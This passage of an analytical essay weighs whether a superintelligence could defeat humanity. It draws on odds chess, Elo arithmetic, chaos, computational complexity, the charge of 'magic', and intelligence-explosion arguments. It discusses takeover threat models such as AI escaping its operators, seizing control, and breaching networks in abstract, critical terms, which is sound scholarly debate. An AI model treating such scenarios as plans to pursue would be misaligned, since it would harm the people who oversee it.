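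The entry describes an imaginary program called RandomBlue to show that one of these two kinds of belief can change while the other stays the same. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal move. If there are twenty and you have no idea, you can give each of them 5 percent. RandomBlue chooses its move by drawing at random from your list. You now have the same expectations about each program's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a fair chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed and you are in more trouble than you realized, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

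Experiments with real chess engines also show that players with similar results can choose different moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared human players with versions of the engine Stockfish that search to limited depths, and so win and lose about as often as people at various levels. These versions chose the same move as the human player only 33 to 41 percent of the time.

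Vinge's point does not hold everywhere, because greater intelligence makes a player unpredictable and dangerous only in a game that leaves room to play better than the opponent does. In noughts and crosses, a careful child already knows the best moves and can force a draw even against a superintelligence.

### The arithmetic of ratings

Chess players put numbers on such predictions with the Elo system, which gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the formula for the stronger player's expected score is:

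expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. When the ratings are equal, d is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. A lead of 400 gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the higher-rated player's expected score to the lower-rated player's by ten.

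The expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can be higher than the chance of winning. A figure of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The formula doesn't use positions or moves, so someone who doesn't know how a bishop moves can use it to place a sensible bet.

A rating summarizes games that the player has already played, under the same rules and with the same pieces as the next one. A newcomer has to play before she can have a rating, because tournament organizers can't calculate one from how clever she is.

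*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this kind of arithmetic without such a record. It puts the average rating in the video game Dota 2 at about 2,000 and the highest at about 14,000, and estimates that every 1,500 points multiply the odds of winning by three. The gap contains eight such steps, which gives odds of 3⁸, or 6,561 to 1. The essay then argues that an AI only slightly more consistent than people at making decisions would take control of events from them. But nobody has a rating for controlling events, because there are no past contests from which to calculate one. The essay instead defines intelligence as whatever allows someone to choose what happens despite opposition, and concludes that "there are no extra argument steps necessary," which is the circular reasoning that critics complain about.

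### What the prediction rests on

One reader replied under Yudkowsky's essay that there is nothing strange about predicting a result without predicting the steps. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature far ahead, but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The reader thought the same was true of Kasparov and the driver. But we know how a thermostat works and have almost no idea how Kasparov wins. We can still predict that he will beat ordinary masters because he has a record of beating them.

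The thermostat comparison helps defenders by making the inference look ordinary, but it also exposes a weakness, because a system with a goal and a reliable way of pursuing it can still fail if the resistance is too great. A working thermostat will not keep a house at 20°C if the heater is too small for a Siberian winter. Owners trust their thermostats because they have seen the heating cope with the local weather.

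A bet on Kasparov against Mr. G rests on a record of past games, a known goal, fixed rules and equal starting forces. The prediction that a superintelligence would defeat humanity has much less of each kind of support. No system has ever fought humanity, so the only records come from other contests.

Defenders can predict that a system would gather resources without knowing its final goal, provided they are right that resources help with most goals. Similarly, Arbital suggests that if we found a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could recognize it as a well-designed way of moving energy without knowing what the energy was for.

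Fixed rules are harder to replace. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Outside chess, nobody has that assurance. The lack of fixed rules may favour the more intelligent side, which can think of more ways to exploit it, but people also have options that chess doesn't allow. In the LessWrong discussion of *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a reader imagines the world's armies catching a rogue AI early, while it still depends on people for electricity and servers. The reader argues that the AI would find it hard to outthink a missile already heading for its server farm.

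The forces in this example are also unequal, since humans start with the armies and the power stations. We can use chess to test directly what happens when the better player starts with less, though not to determine how such a conflict would end.

### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

When chess players are badly mismatched, the stronger one can give odds, which means starting without some pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used this custom to ask how far skill can make up for weaker forces.

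For some time, chess engines' superiority over humans did not seem to extend very far beyond symmetric contests. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claimed that the engine AlphaZero was superhuman only in such contests. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo, which played without a knight, 5–1, according to Gwern's *‘AI chess’ directory*. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon describes a final game so blocked by pawns that no tactics were left and Komodo could not use its strengths. He slowly worked his way to a win on move 85.

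Ordinary engines are bad at this kind of game because they look for the move that is best against perfect replies. Without a queen, every move loses against perfect replies, so the engine picks the one that delays defeat the longest. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free engine, have built versions that instead choose moves likely to lead people into mistakes. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these bots on his home computers, explains that searching deeper can make them worse. Kaufman (2025) writes in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that the developers at first limited the search to 20,000 positions per move at knight odds and 800 at queen odds. With these limits, a bot will still try a trick that a person is likely to miss, even if another engine would spot it. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a further change to the search that added about 150 rating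 points against people online. Sadler, a grandmaster who comments on engine games, finds that creating and keeping tension matters much more at odds than playing the best moves.

Leela improved quickly. In March 2024, it played without a knight against David Navara and lost clearly. Kaufman's *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match* (2024) lists Navara as 24th in the world at rapid chess. Nine months later, with a network trained for odds, Leela beat Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating. Both results appear in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Later ones come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from Kaufman's posts in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) and *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. Blass (2025) quotes others in the discussion of the Benjamin match. In the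 table, "3+2" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move, and a draw counts as half a point.

| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time for the human | Score, human–Leela | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara | mostly 3+2 | 7–3 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | mostly 3+2 | 4.5–9.5 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, then world number 2 | 3+2 | 0.5–8.5 | Kaufman |
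| Knight | Alexei Sarana | 3+1 | 0.5–12.5 | Kaufman |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | blitz | 2–14 | Kaufman |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60+30 | 4.5–3.5 | Blass |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3+2 | 4.5–9.5 | Kaufman |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3+2 | 14.5–44.5 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, none a grandmaster | 90+30 | 9–22 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen, for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3+1 | 20–14 | Leela Chess Zero |
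| Queen | Players rated over 3000 at one-minute chess on the site Lichess | 1+0 | 83–363 | Blass |
| Queen | Levy Rozman, an international master | 5+3 | 3–2 | Kaufman |

Xiong's win is an exception. Kaufman had offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games, and several other grandmasters tried and failed.

These scores show that a superhuman player doesn't need equal forces to beat an expert. In fast games, skill can outweigh a rook even against some of the best players in the world. The games also show that a player with a winning position must still play accurately to win. In Jerusalem, nobody with an accuracy below 97 percent, as Lichess measures it, beat the bot at rook odds, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. The engine doesn't have to be perfect either. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions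 that Stockfish misjudges, although it can easily beat any human player.

But how much skill matters depends heavily on the terms of the contest. Benjamin had a much lower rating than Caruana and still won his match, with an hour on his clock instead of three minutes. In Jerusalem the bot scored 22 points in 31 games, or 0.71. By the Elo formula, that corresponds to a lead of 155 points over opponents with an average rating of 2166, so the bot performed like a player rated 2321. Against the top grandmasters in blitz it scored 0.75, which gives 2909 by the same calculation. The two results are almost 600 points apart, although the handicap was a rook in both cases. Leela Chess Zero estimates that in long games, a player rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds.

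These figures need some caution because most come from the developers and many of the games were informal online ones. In Jerusalem, at least, there was prize money and the organizers took precautions against cheating. The bots had also played more than a million games on Lichess by December 2025, and the developers could adjust them after seeing how people beat them. A system trying to take over a country couldn't practice against the same country thousands of times.

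Nobody could have worked out any of these scores from the engine's rating in ordinary chess. People had to play the games to find out how much material a given advantage in skill was worth. A critic who generalized from Smerdon's victory would have badly underestimated the later bots. A defender would have been wrong to predict that Benjamin would lose just because his opponent was superhuman.

### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

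A more general argument against predicting what a superintelligence would do comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by rational means what people will discover later. Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. So nobody can predict history insofar as it depends on such discoveries. The physicist David Deutsch developed the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls such forecasts prophecy rather than prediction. People in 1900 couldn't estimate how likely nuclear power or the internet was to change their world, because they hadn't thought of either.

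This is close to Vinge's point about chess. Predicting a scientific discovery requires making it, just as predicting a brilliant move requires finding it. If a superintelligence would win using science that nobody has yet, nobody can describe its method today, so a critic who won't accept the prediction without that description is asking for the impossible. The critic can still reasonably ask whether any method we already know of would be enough.

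People can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing which discovery will produce it, because it would come about whichever discovery they made. Popper himself allowed for predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore correctly predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep growing rapidly, although nobody then knew most of the manufacturing methods that would make this possible. But such forecasts can also fail. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to release fusion energy under control within two decades, and seventy years later there is still no fusion power station. Moore had several years of rising component counts to extend, whereas nobody had yet got useful energy out of a controlled fusion reaction when Bhabha made his prediction.

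Someone who agrees with Deutsch can add that chess makes outcomes look too predictable, because its pieces and rules are fixed from the start. In a struggle between people and AI systems, both sides would keep discovering things, and the result might depend on who discovered what first. That makes it harder to forecast confidently either that the machines would win or that people would find a defence in time.

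Being unable to say how a superintelligence would win doesn't refute the prediction that it would, just as not knowing Kasparov's next move is no reason to bet against him. But people who bet on Kasparov have seen his results. Someone who predicts that an AI system would defeat humanity needs independent evidence that it would be superior in that particular contest, given the forces each side would have.

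## The charge of magic and the limits on what intelligence can do

A bet on Kasparov to win at chess is safe partly because everyone knows what he can't do, such as move a rook diagonally or checkmate with a lone king. Critics who talk of magic complain that defenders of the case for AI risk set no such limits on a superintelligence.

### What the critics say

Brooks, in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), starts from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. He imagines bringing Isaac Newton from the late seventeenth century to the present-day chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, and handing him an iPhone that plays a film and some church music and shows him his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Brooks thinks that Newton, though he had explained the colours of light, would have no idea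 how the device worked, and so no idea what it couldn't do. Newton might expect it to work forever, as a prism does, because he didn't know enough about electricity to suspect that it needed charging. He had never managed to separate chemistry from alchemy, so he might also wonder whether a device that gave light without fire could turn lead into gold.

Brooks thinks we are in the same position with technology far enough in the future. When he debates artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could act in the world much as people do, others tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be. He replies, "That is not an argument." Nobody knows the properties of such a machine, so people can credit it with any power they like, and no observation could prove them wrong.

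Brooks's complaint about claims that no evidence could refute doesn't depend on AI being weak, so it applies as well now as it did in 2017. Some of his other evidence is out of date. He wrote that a program able to label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of telling anyone whether a person can eat a Frisbee, but chatbots now answer such questions easily. Brooks returns to his list of sins in a later blog post about the hype over generative AI and humanoid robots.

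The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that there is no evidence that intelligence can grow without limit. He writes that temperature, space and speed are all finite, so intelligence presumably is too, and asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?"

The geneticist Preston Estep has used a Sidney Harris cartoon to make a related complaint. In the cartoon, a scientist has covered a blackboard with equations, but the middle step reads "Then a miracle occurs", and a colleague suggests that he be more explicit about it. In the argument about AI, the miracle would come between building a very intelligent machine and losing control of the world to it.

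### Three meanings of "magic"

The word "magic" can mean that something would break the laws of physics, that it has no stated limits, or that the speaker can't describe how it would work. Critics often move between these meanings, and only the first two are faults in a claim.

If a plan requires a perpetual motion machine, it will fail however intelligent the planner is. A claim that puts no limits on what intelligence can do is faulty for the reason Brooks gives. Suppose someone says that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. When shown a stubborn listener, he answers that a real superintelligence would have found a better argument. He would give the same answer about any listener, so we can't use his claim to predict what would happen.

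A defender can correct this without knowing the limits of what a superintelligence could do. If an engineer says that a bridge will hold at least ten tonnes, anyone can test this with a ten-tonne lorry, even though she hasn't said what load would break it. The case for AI risk likewise needs to show only that some system would be good enough at certain tasks to prevail. Brooks's complaint is fair against people who say "it could do anything", but not against someone who names the tasks and says how well the system would have to do them.

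A prediction can still be reasonable when no one can describe the method, as the bet on Kasparov showed. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they were right to expect it to work. Newton would not have needed to know what a transistor was to discover one of the phone's limits. He could have left it on overnight and found that it ran out of power. If he had insisted that the phone could do only what he could explain, he would have been wrong about nearly everything it did.

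The scientist in the cartoon can't skip a step because he is writing a proof, which is invalid if any step is missing. But a forecast can still be credible without one of its steps if there is other evidence for the result, as there was with aspirin.

### Finite limits can be a long way off

Machines are subject to the same physical laws as people. *Superintelligence* means better thinking, and no amount of thinking can make a signal travel faster than light. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* adds that even a superintelligence with a better understanding of physics would very probably not overturn the laws we already know.

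But those laws leave a lot of room. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, and light travels more than two million times faster. Kelly is right that intelligence can't be infinite, but the defenders' argument doesn't require it to be. Speed is also finite, yet an airliner flies about twenty times as fast as the best sprinter runs while staying below a millionth of the speed of light.

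Machines already exceed humans in at least some abilities, which partly answers Kelly's question about whether the limit could be us. Chess engines play far better than people, and Kelly himself says that calculators and search engines exceed us in certain respects. He mainly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so no single machine will beat people at everything, just as no single machine outdoes the human body at every physical task.

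The neuroscientist Erik Hoel gives a reason for expecting this in a July 2017 essay, since updated on his blog, The Intrinsic Perspective. He asks readers to imagine a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than the creatures that live there. It would have to be hardier than a tardigrade, breed faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such an animal, but nobody could build it, because whatever adapts a body to one environment makes it worse in others. Hoel thinks the same is true of minds. He writes that no single brain or network can play perfect Go, tell a funny story, bluff at poker, factor huge numbers and plan world domination.

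Hoel takes the name of his principle from the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which show that a method that does better on one class of problems must do worse on another. For example, two programs see the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and have to guess the next one. One predicts that the pattern will continue, and the other predicts that it will break. If we count every possible continuation equally, each program is right half the time, the same as a coin toss. In practice the first program does better, because real patterns often do continue. Hoel knows that the theorems cover all possible problems without weighting them by how likely they are, so he relies on a looser principle of trade-offs rather than on the proof itself.

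The looser principle is plausible, but it doesn't show that people are near the limit. A reader replied to Hoel that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, regardless of the theorems. There may be a point beyond which getting better at one thing requires getting worse at something else, but people may be far from it, just as the speed of light leaves room for machines that are very fast by human standards. The reader also suggested that software could rearrange itself for each task, or give up abilities that our ancestors needed and a computer doesn't, such as throwing stones. The argument for AI risk also doesn't require a system that is best at everything. Orcas swim much better than people, for example, but ships still endanger them.

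In an update, Hoel concedes part of this. He notes that single systems now do well at many tasks, and he expects to see AI roughly as general as humans in his lifetime. He still doubts that it will have "genie-like properties".

### Chaos and the length of a forecast

Some limits are much closer. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) look for tasks so hard that even an unlimited mind could do little better than we do. They find such tasks in chaotic systems, where a small error about the present grows exponentially until the forecast is useless. Weather is the standard example. They write that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess from historical records for the same place.

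The arithmetic of such forecasts is simple. If an error starts at size e and doubles every T days, then after t days it has grown to:

error = e × 2^(t/T)

The forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size we can tolerate, E. It therefore lasts for:

t = T × log₂(E/e)

Better instruments make e smaller, but because of the logarithm, the forecast lengthens very slowly. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a thousandfold improvement adds about ten doubling times, or 10T days. Suppose errors double every day and today's forecasts are good for ten days. Measurements a thousand times better would give us twenty days, and measurements a million times better would give us thirty. To forecast a whole year, we would have to improve our measurements by a factor of 2³⁵⁵, a number with 107 digits. In the real atmosphere, small disturbances grow faster than large ones, so we would gain even less.

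In a companion piece, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works through a case in which the errors grow from the size of an atom. The player tries to keep a ball bouncing between three round discs on a frictionless table. Each disc has a radius R of 2 centimetres and is at least L = 5 centimetres from the others. Two possible paths for the ball, parallel and a tiny distance d apart, strike the first disc at slightly different points. Because the disc is curved, the directions its surface faces at those points differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this angle, so the two paths leave the disc at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they have travelled the distance L to the next disc, they are at least (2L/R) × d apart, which is five times as far as before.

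Over twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹² to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next one. Heninger points out that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the error would exceed the disc's radius on the fourth bounce, so a millionfold improvement in accuracy gains the player only eight more bounces.

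Heninger concludes from this that there is a limit to how well anyone can play, because a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan to do consistently well. That doesn't follow, as he partly concedes when he describes how professionals play. They avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay argues that control usually works this way. Another commenter repeats a claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they are tired.

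Steering works because a player who can keep correcting the ball doesn't need a long forecast. If a machine could measure and nudge the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce, the error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next disc. The machine could then correct it and keep the ball bouncing indefinitely. Fusion researchers do something similar when they hold extremely chaotic plasma in place with simple magnetic controls that react very fast. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which swings chaotically but will stand upright if it is vibrated quickly enough. The essay also argues that if chaos made planning impossible, people couldn't plan either. To rule out a superintelligence on these grounds, a critic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns worth finding, which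 nobody has done.

Heninger and Johnson are more careful, and accept that one can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system without being able to predict its details. Nobody can forecast the temperature in London at noon on a given day next July, but it will very probably be warmer than in January. A reader of their essay objects that it merges two questions, whether a superintelligence would be omniscient and whether it could be far more capable than people. A computer that imitated ten trillion clever and conscientious people, working together at a hundred times human speed, would not be omniscient, but it would still be far more capable than we are.

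However, another reader points out that control over a chaotic system lasts only as long as the intervention does, so whoever steers it must keep their sensors and some means of acting. Opponents who react faster can also undo the steering, even with much less intelligence. This matters for manipulation, because Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable even in principle. If they are right, a machine might have to keep talking to a person to keep influencing him, and one reader suggests that he could shake off the influence by going on a retreat in the countryside. But ordinary swindlers manipulate people without forecasting anyone's thoughts in detail, because they write to thousands of people and need only a few to answer.

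### Problems that are hard for everyone

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The classic example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. For ten cities there are 181,440 possible trips, and for twenty there are about 61 quadrillion. Some methods are much faster than checking every trip, but nobody has found one that is fast for every list, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. They call this problem and many others "NP-hard".

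*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Pebblebed, 2025), an essay by a critic of AI safety research published by a venture capital firm, argues that complexity theory provides the limits that talk about superintelligence lacks. Its results apply to every ordinary computer, however clever the program. The essay suggests that people who worry about AI should build barriers out of computationally hard problems, as cryptographers do. Exotic hardware probably wouldn't help a machine get past these limits. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson (2005) surveys proposals for solving such problems with soap bubbles, quantum computers and even time travel, and doesn't believe that any of them would do it efficiently.

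The theorems are about the general case, though, and most real problems are easier. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists ways around the theorems, such as accepting an answer that is very good but not perfect, using a method that is slow only on unusual inputs, or changing the problem. For example, warehouse owners can paint lines on the floor so that their robots don't need to see as well as people. Researchers have found the shortest trip through 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they found a route within 0.0474 percent of the best possible length, which is less than 500 metres extra on a journey of 1,000 kilometres. Chess and Go are also very hard in the formal sense, and machines beat us at both. *10 quick takes about AGI* concludes that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or of people.

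That goes too far. In an online discussion of Gwern's essay, lazygraduatestudent, who studies complexity theory, replies that many problems are hard in practice as well as in the worst case, and that predicting chaotic systems may be one. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* argues that language models face the same difficulty. They do reasonably well on hard problems using rules of thumb, but finding the optimum takes exponentially more computation, and users can double their spending only so many times.

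Neither of these points means that people would be safe from a machine that is merely better than they are. Hard problems are hard for us too, and Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots wouldn't need to solve them perfectly to defeat humanity. They would only need better rules of thumb than ours. Defences that rely on hard problems can also often be bypassed. A superintelligence probably couldn't read a well-encrypted message by calculation alone, but the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency describe other ways to get at encrypted information, including intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables and stealing keys.

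### Missing data

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no mind could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about every paper on the subject, because the papers don't contain the answer. Someone has to do the experiments, and many will give contradictory results that call for more experiments.

A guessing game shows what intelligence can and can't do. I think of a whole number between 1 and 1,000,000, and you try to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. If you ask "Is it 1?", then "Is it 2?" and so on, you will need about half a million questions on average. If you ask each time whether the number is in the lower half of the remaining range, you will need at most twenty. Better thinking makes that enormous difference, but no strategy can guarantee success with ten questions, because ten answers can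 distinguish only 1,024 possibilities.

A commenter on Heninger's pinball essay applies this to medicine, with invented figures. Suppose we know from existing records only that the chance that spinach causes some illness is between 30 and 70 percent. A superintelligence that had read everything and matched grocery receipts with medical records might narrow this to between 56 and 68 percent, but it would need new measurements to do better. The commenter infers that we could control AI by controlling its access to data and equipment, and that most stories of catastrophe are therefore wrong.

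Readers who replied accept that data can run out but deny that anyone knows at what point. A program that watches professional Go players can't always tell who will win, yet it can learn to beat them. Another reader points out that people designed an mRNA vaccine in two days, although testing took much longer. That example supports both sides, since the designers relied on years of earlier laboratory work.

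A machine can also gather new data by buying it, asking people for it or running experiments, although experiments take time and often permission. Kelly's objection is very strong against a system that can only read old papers. It is weaker against one that directs a laboratory, where skill at choosing experiments becomes valuable, as skill at choosing questions is in the guessing game.

### People who already seem to do magic

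Defenders sometimes answer the charge of magic by pointing to things people have done. In *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, Expertium agrees that nobody can override the laws of physics, but argues that feats well within those laws look impossible to most of us. Readers of the LessWrong version had doubts about every example.

| Person | The feat | What readers replied |
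|---|---|---|
| Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs come from | Recognized Indonesia from a picture of blue sky and Jordan from its pavement | The video shows only his best guesses, and he credits practice |
| Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, drug trafficker | Ran a drug empire from prison | He had money for bribes, and his brother ran the business |
| Stephen Wiltshire, artist | Drew New York on a nineteen-foot sheet after twenty minutes in a helicopter, with the right number of windows | A camera can do the same |
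| Magnus Carlsen, chess champion | Played ten people at once while blindfolded | Strong players already picture the board in their heads |
| Chris Voss, FBI negotiator | Persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender, by telephone | Surrounded robbers may well do best to surrender |

The examples do refute one argument, that if we can't imagine how to do something, nobody can do it. Few people would have guessed that a photograph of pavement contains enough information to identify a country. People have often been wrong about what a trained person can do, so a critic should be cautious about saying "no amount of intelligence could do that."

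But our surprise at a skill depends on how little we know about it, and is weak evidence of how much power the skill brings. Four of the five are experts in one narrow field, and Guzmán's case may have more to do with money than with intelligence. One of Expertium's readers says that he could copy the helicopter drawing with a camera and Carlsen's play with a chess engine, and would not become "god emperor" by doing so. Another suggests imagining a machine that can copy every human ability and use them all at once. Such a machine would certainly be formidable, but, as a third reader replies, assuming it already assumes most of the conclusion. Expertium ends by inviting readers to imagine what an AGI could do if people can do this much, but imagination sets no limits, which is the problem Brooks described.

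### Putting "magic" in place of "intelligence"

Yudkowsky, whose arguments often provoke the charge of magic, proposed a good test for it. In his essay *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), he takes sentences that explain something by calling it "emergent" and replaces that word with "magical". "Life is an emergent phenomenon" becomes "Life is a magical phenomenon". If we learn as much about how life behaves from the new sentence as from the old one, "emergent" explained nothing.

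The same substitution works on "intelligence". Consider this claim: "The system would escape from its operators because it is vastly more intelligent than they are." Unless someone has said what the intelligence consists of, the claim would give us just as much reason to expect an escape if "magical" replaced "intelligent". Like the sleeping power of opium, the word then names a cause but doesn't help us predict its effects.

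Another example is "The system would get into the bank's network because it finds flaws in such software faster than the bank's staff can repair them." Replacing that explanation with "magic" would lose information, because we can measure how fast each side works, and the sentence would be false if the staff were quicker. The sentence doesn't mention superintelligence and could describe a fairly ordinary program. It also doesn't cover what the program could do once it was inside the network.

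Many uses of "intelligent" fall between these two. "It will probably be good at physics, because it is more intelligent than the last model" gives some information if earlier models that did better on one kind of test also did better on others. "Intelligent" then refers to an observed pattern, which "magic" would not. The word becomes uninformative again when someone uses it to explain how an AI could seize a country, because the pattern never included that.

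Critics can fail the test too. "The plan would fail because the real world is complex" is no more informative than "The plan would fail by magic" unless the critic says which complication would stop it. We also can't tell from the slogan "intelligence is not magic" whether a particular feat is possible. A critic has to name a limit, such as the twelve bounces of the pinball, and show that the plan would run into it.

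A sentence that fails the test can still be true (opium does put people to sleep), but it lacks an explanation. Yudkowsky and a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, used to say "magic" when they reached a step they didn't understand in their work on AI, so that they wouldn't mistake a name for an explanation. A defender who writes "and then, by magic, the system gets control of the army" at least shows the reader which step needs evidence.

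## How much more capable systems would come about

Defenders of the case for AI risk have explained how superintelligence could come about, although Newport complained that they never do. The best-known explanation, which dates from 1965, is that machines able to do AI research would improve themselves faster and faster. Other defenders extrapolate from the progress that researchers have measured over the past few years, an argument that doesn't require machines to improve themselves.

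### Good's argument and its missing premise

I. J. Good thought that his ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. His argument depends on how much each generation of machines improves on the last, which he didn't say. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, on some agreed scale, the fiftieth successor will be about 117 times as intelligent as the original. But if each machine still designs a better one and the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then to 2.5, no machine in the series will ever be 22 percent more intelligent than the original.

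Chalmers supplied the missing premise in 2010 and called it the proportionality thesis. As Thorstad quotes it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems". As evidence, Chalmers cites the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person, which he considers fairly small, even though Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

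Thorstad objects that the Turing example is a single case from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that the returns would stay high through many rounds of improvement. It also concerns the ability to design computers rather than intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design one. And it isn't obvious that the difference between Turing and an average person was small, or that his machines could design anything.

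These are good objections to the evidence for the proportionality thesis. They show that the thesis isn't circular, though not that it is false. A machine could far outdo its makers at law and languages and still be no better than they are at designing machines, so proportionality is a claim about the world that needs more support than one example.

### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats Good's argument as a question about investment. An AI can put its thinking into better algorithms or faster computers, which let it do more thinking. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Neutrons in the reactor could split uranium atoms, which released more neutrons. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if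 k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

In Fermi's reactor k was only 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. It grew that slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons come out late, and without them k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it adds. Fermi understood this in advance and could raise k in careful steps. Yudkowsky thinks nobody understands AI well enough for calculations that exact, but he hopes people can at least work out which of three cases we are in.

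| Value of k | Yudkowsky's name for it | Argument for it | What would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | On many problems, each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing | Millions of machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one, and life would go on much as before |
| Slightly above 1 | Intelligence combustion | The world economy, full of clever people who reinvest their gains, has grown roughly exponentially for decades | Growth would speed up gradually as AI took over more of the work |
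| Well above 1 | Intelligence explosion | Human evolution, and the ability of an AI to improve its own mind | One system would improve very quickly by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing hardware |

The argument from evolution is that if every further gain in intelligence required exponentially more work, evolution should have needed far longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It did not need ten times as long. Yudkowsky adds that farming, science and computers gave people no way to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to improve its own mind, so he expects it to improve much faster than human civilization has.

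The fossil record is evidence against the idea that further gains in intelligence always become steeply harder to achieve. But it covers only the range from apes to humans, and nobody has a scale that could show the two steps were equally large. Natural selection also works very differently from engineering, so a step may be easy for one and hard for the other. Yudkowsky calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified" and analyses it at greater length later in the paper.

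### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Many defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis expect machines far beyond the human level. Chalmers considers a machine that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that such rapid growth would last.

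Rapid growth often doesn't last. A 1960 model extended the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. It is now 2026, and in the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites, the population levels off at about 11 billion by 2100.

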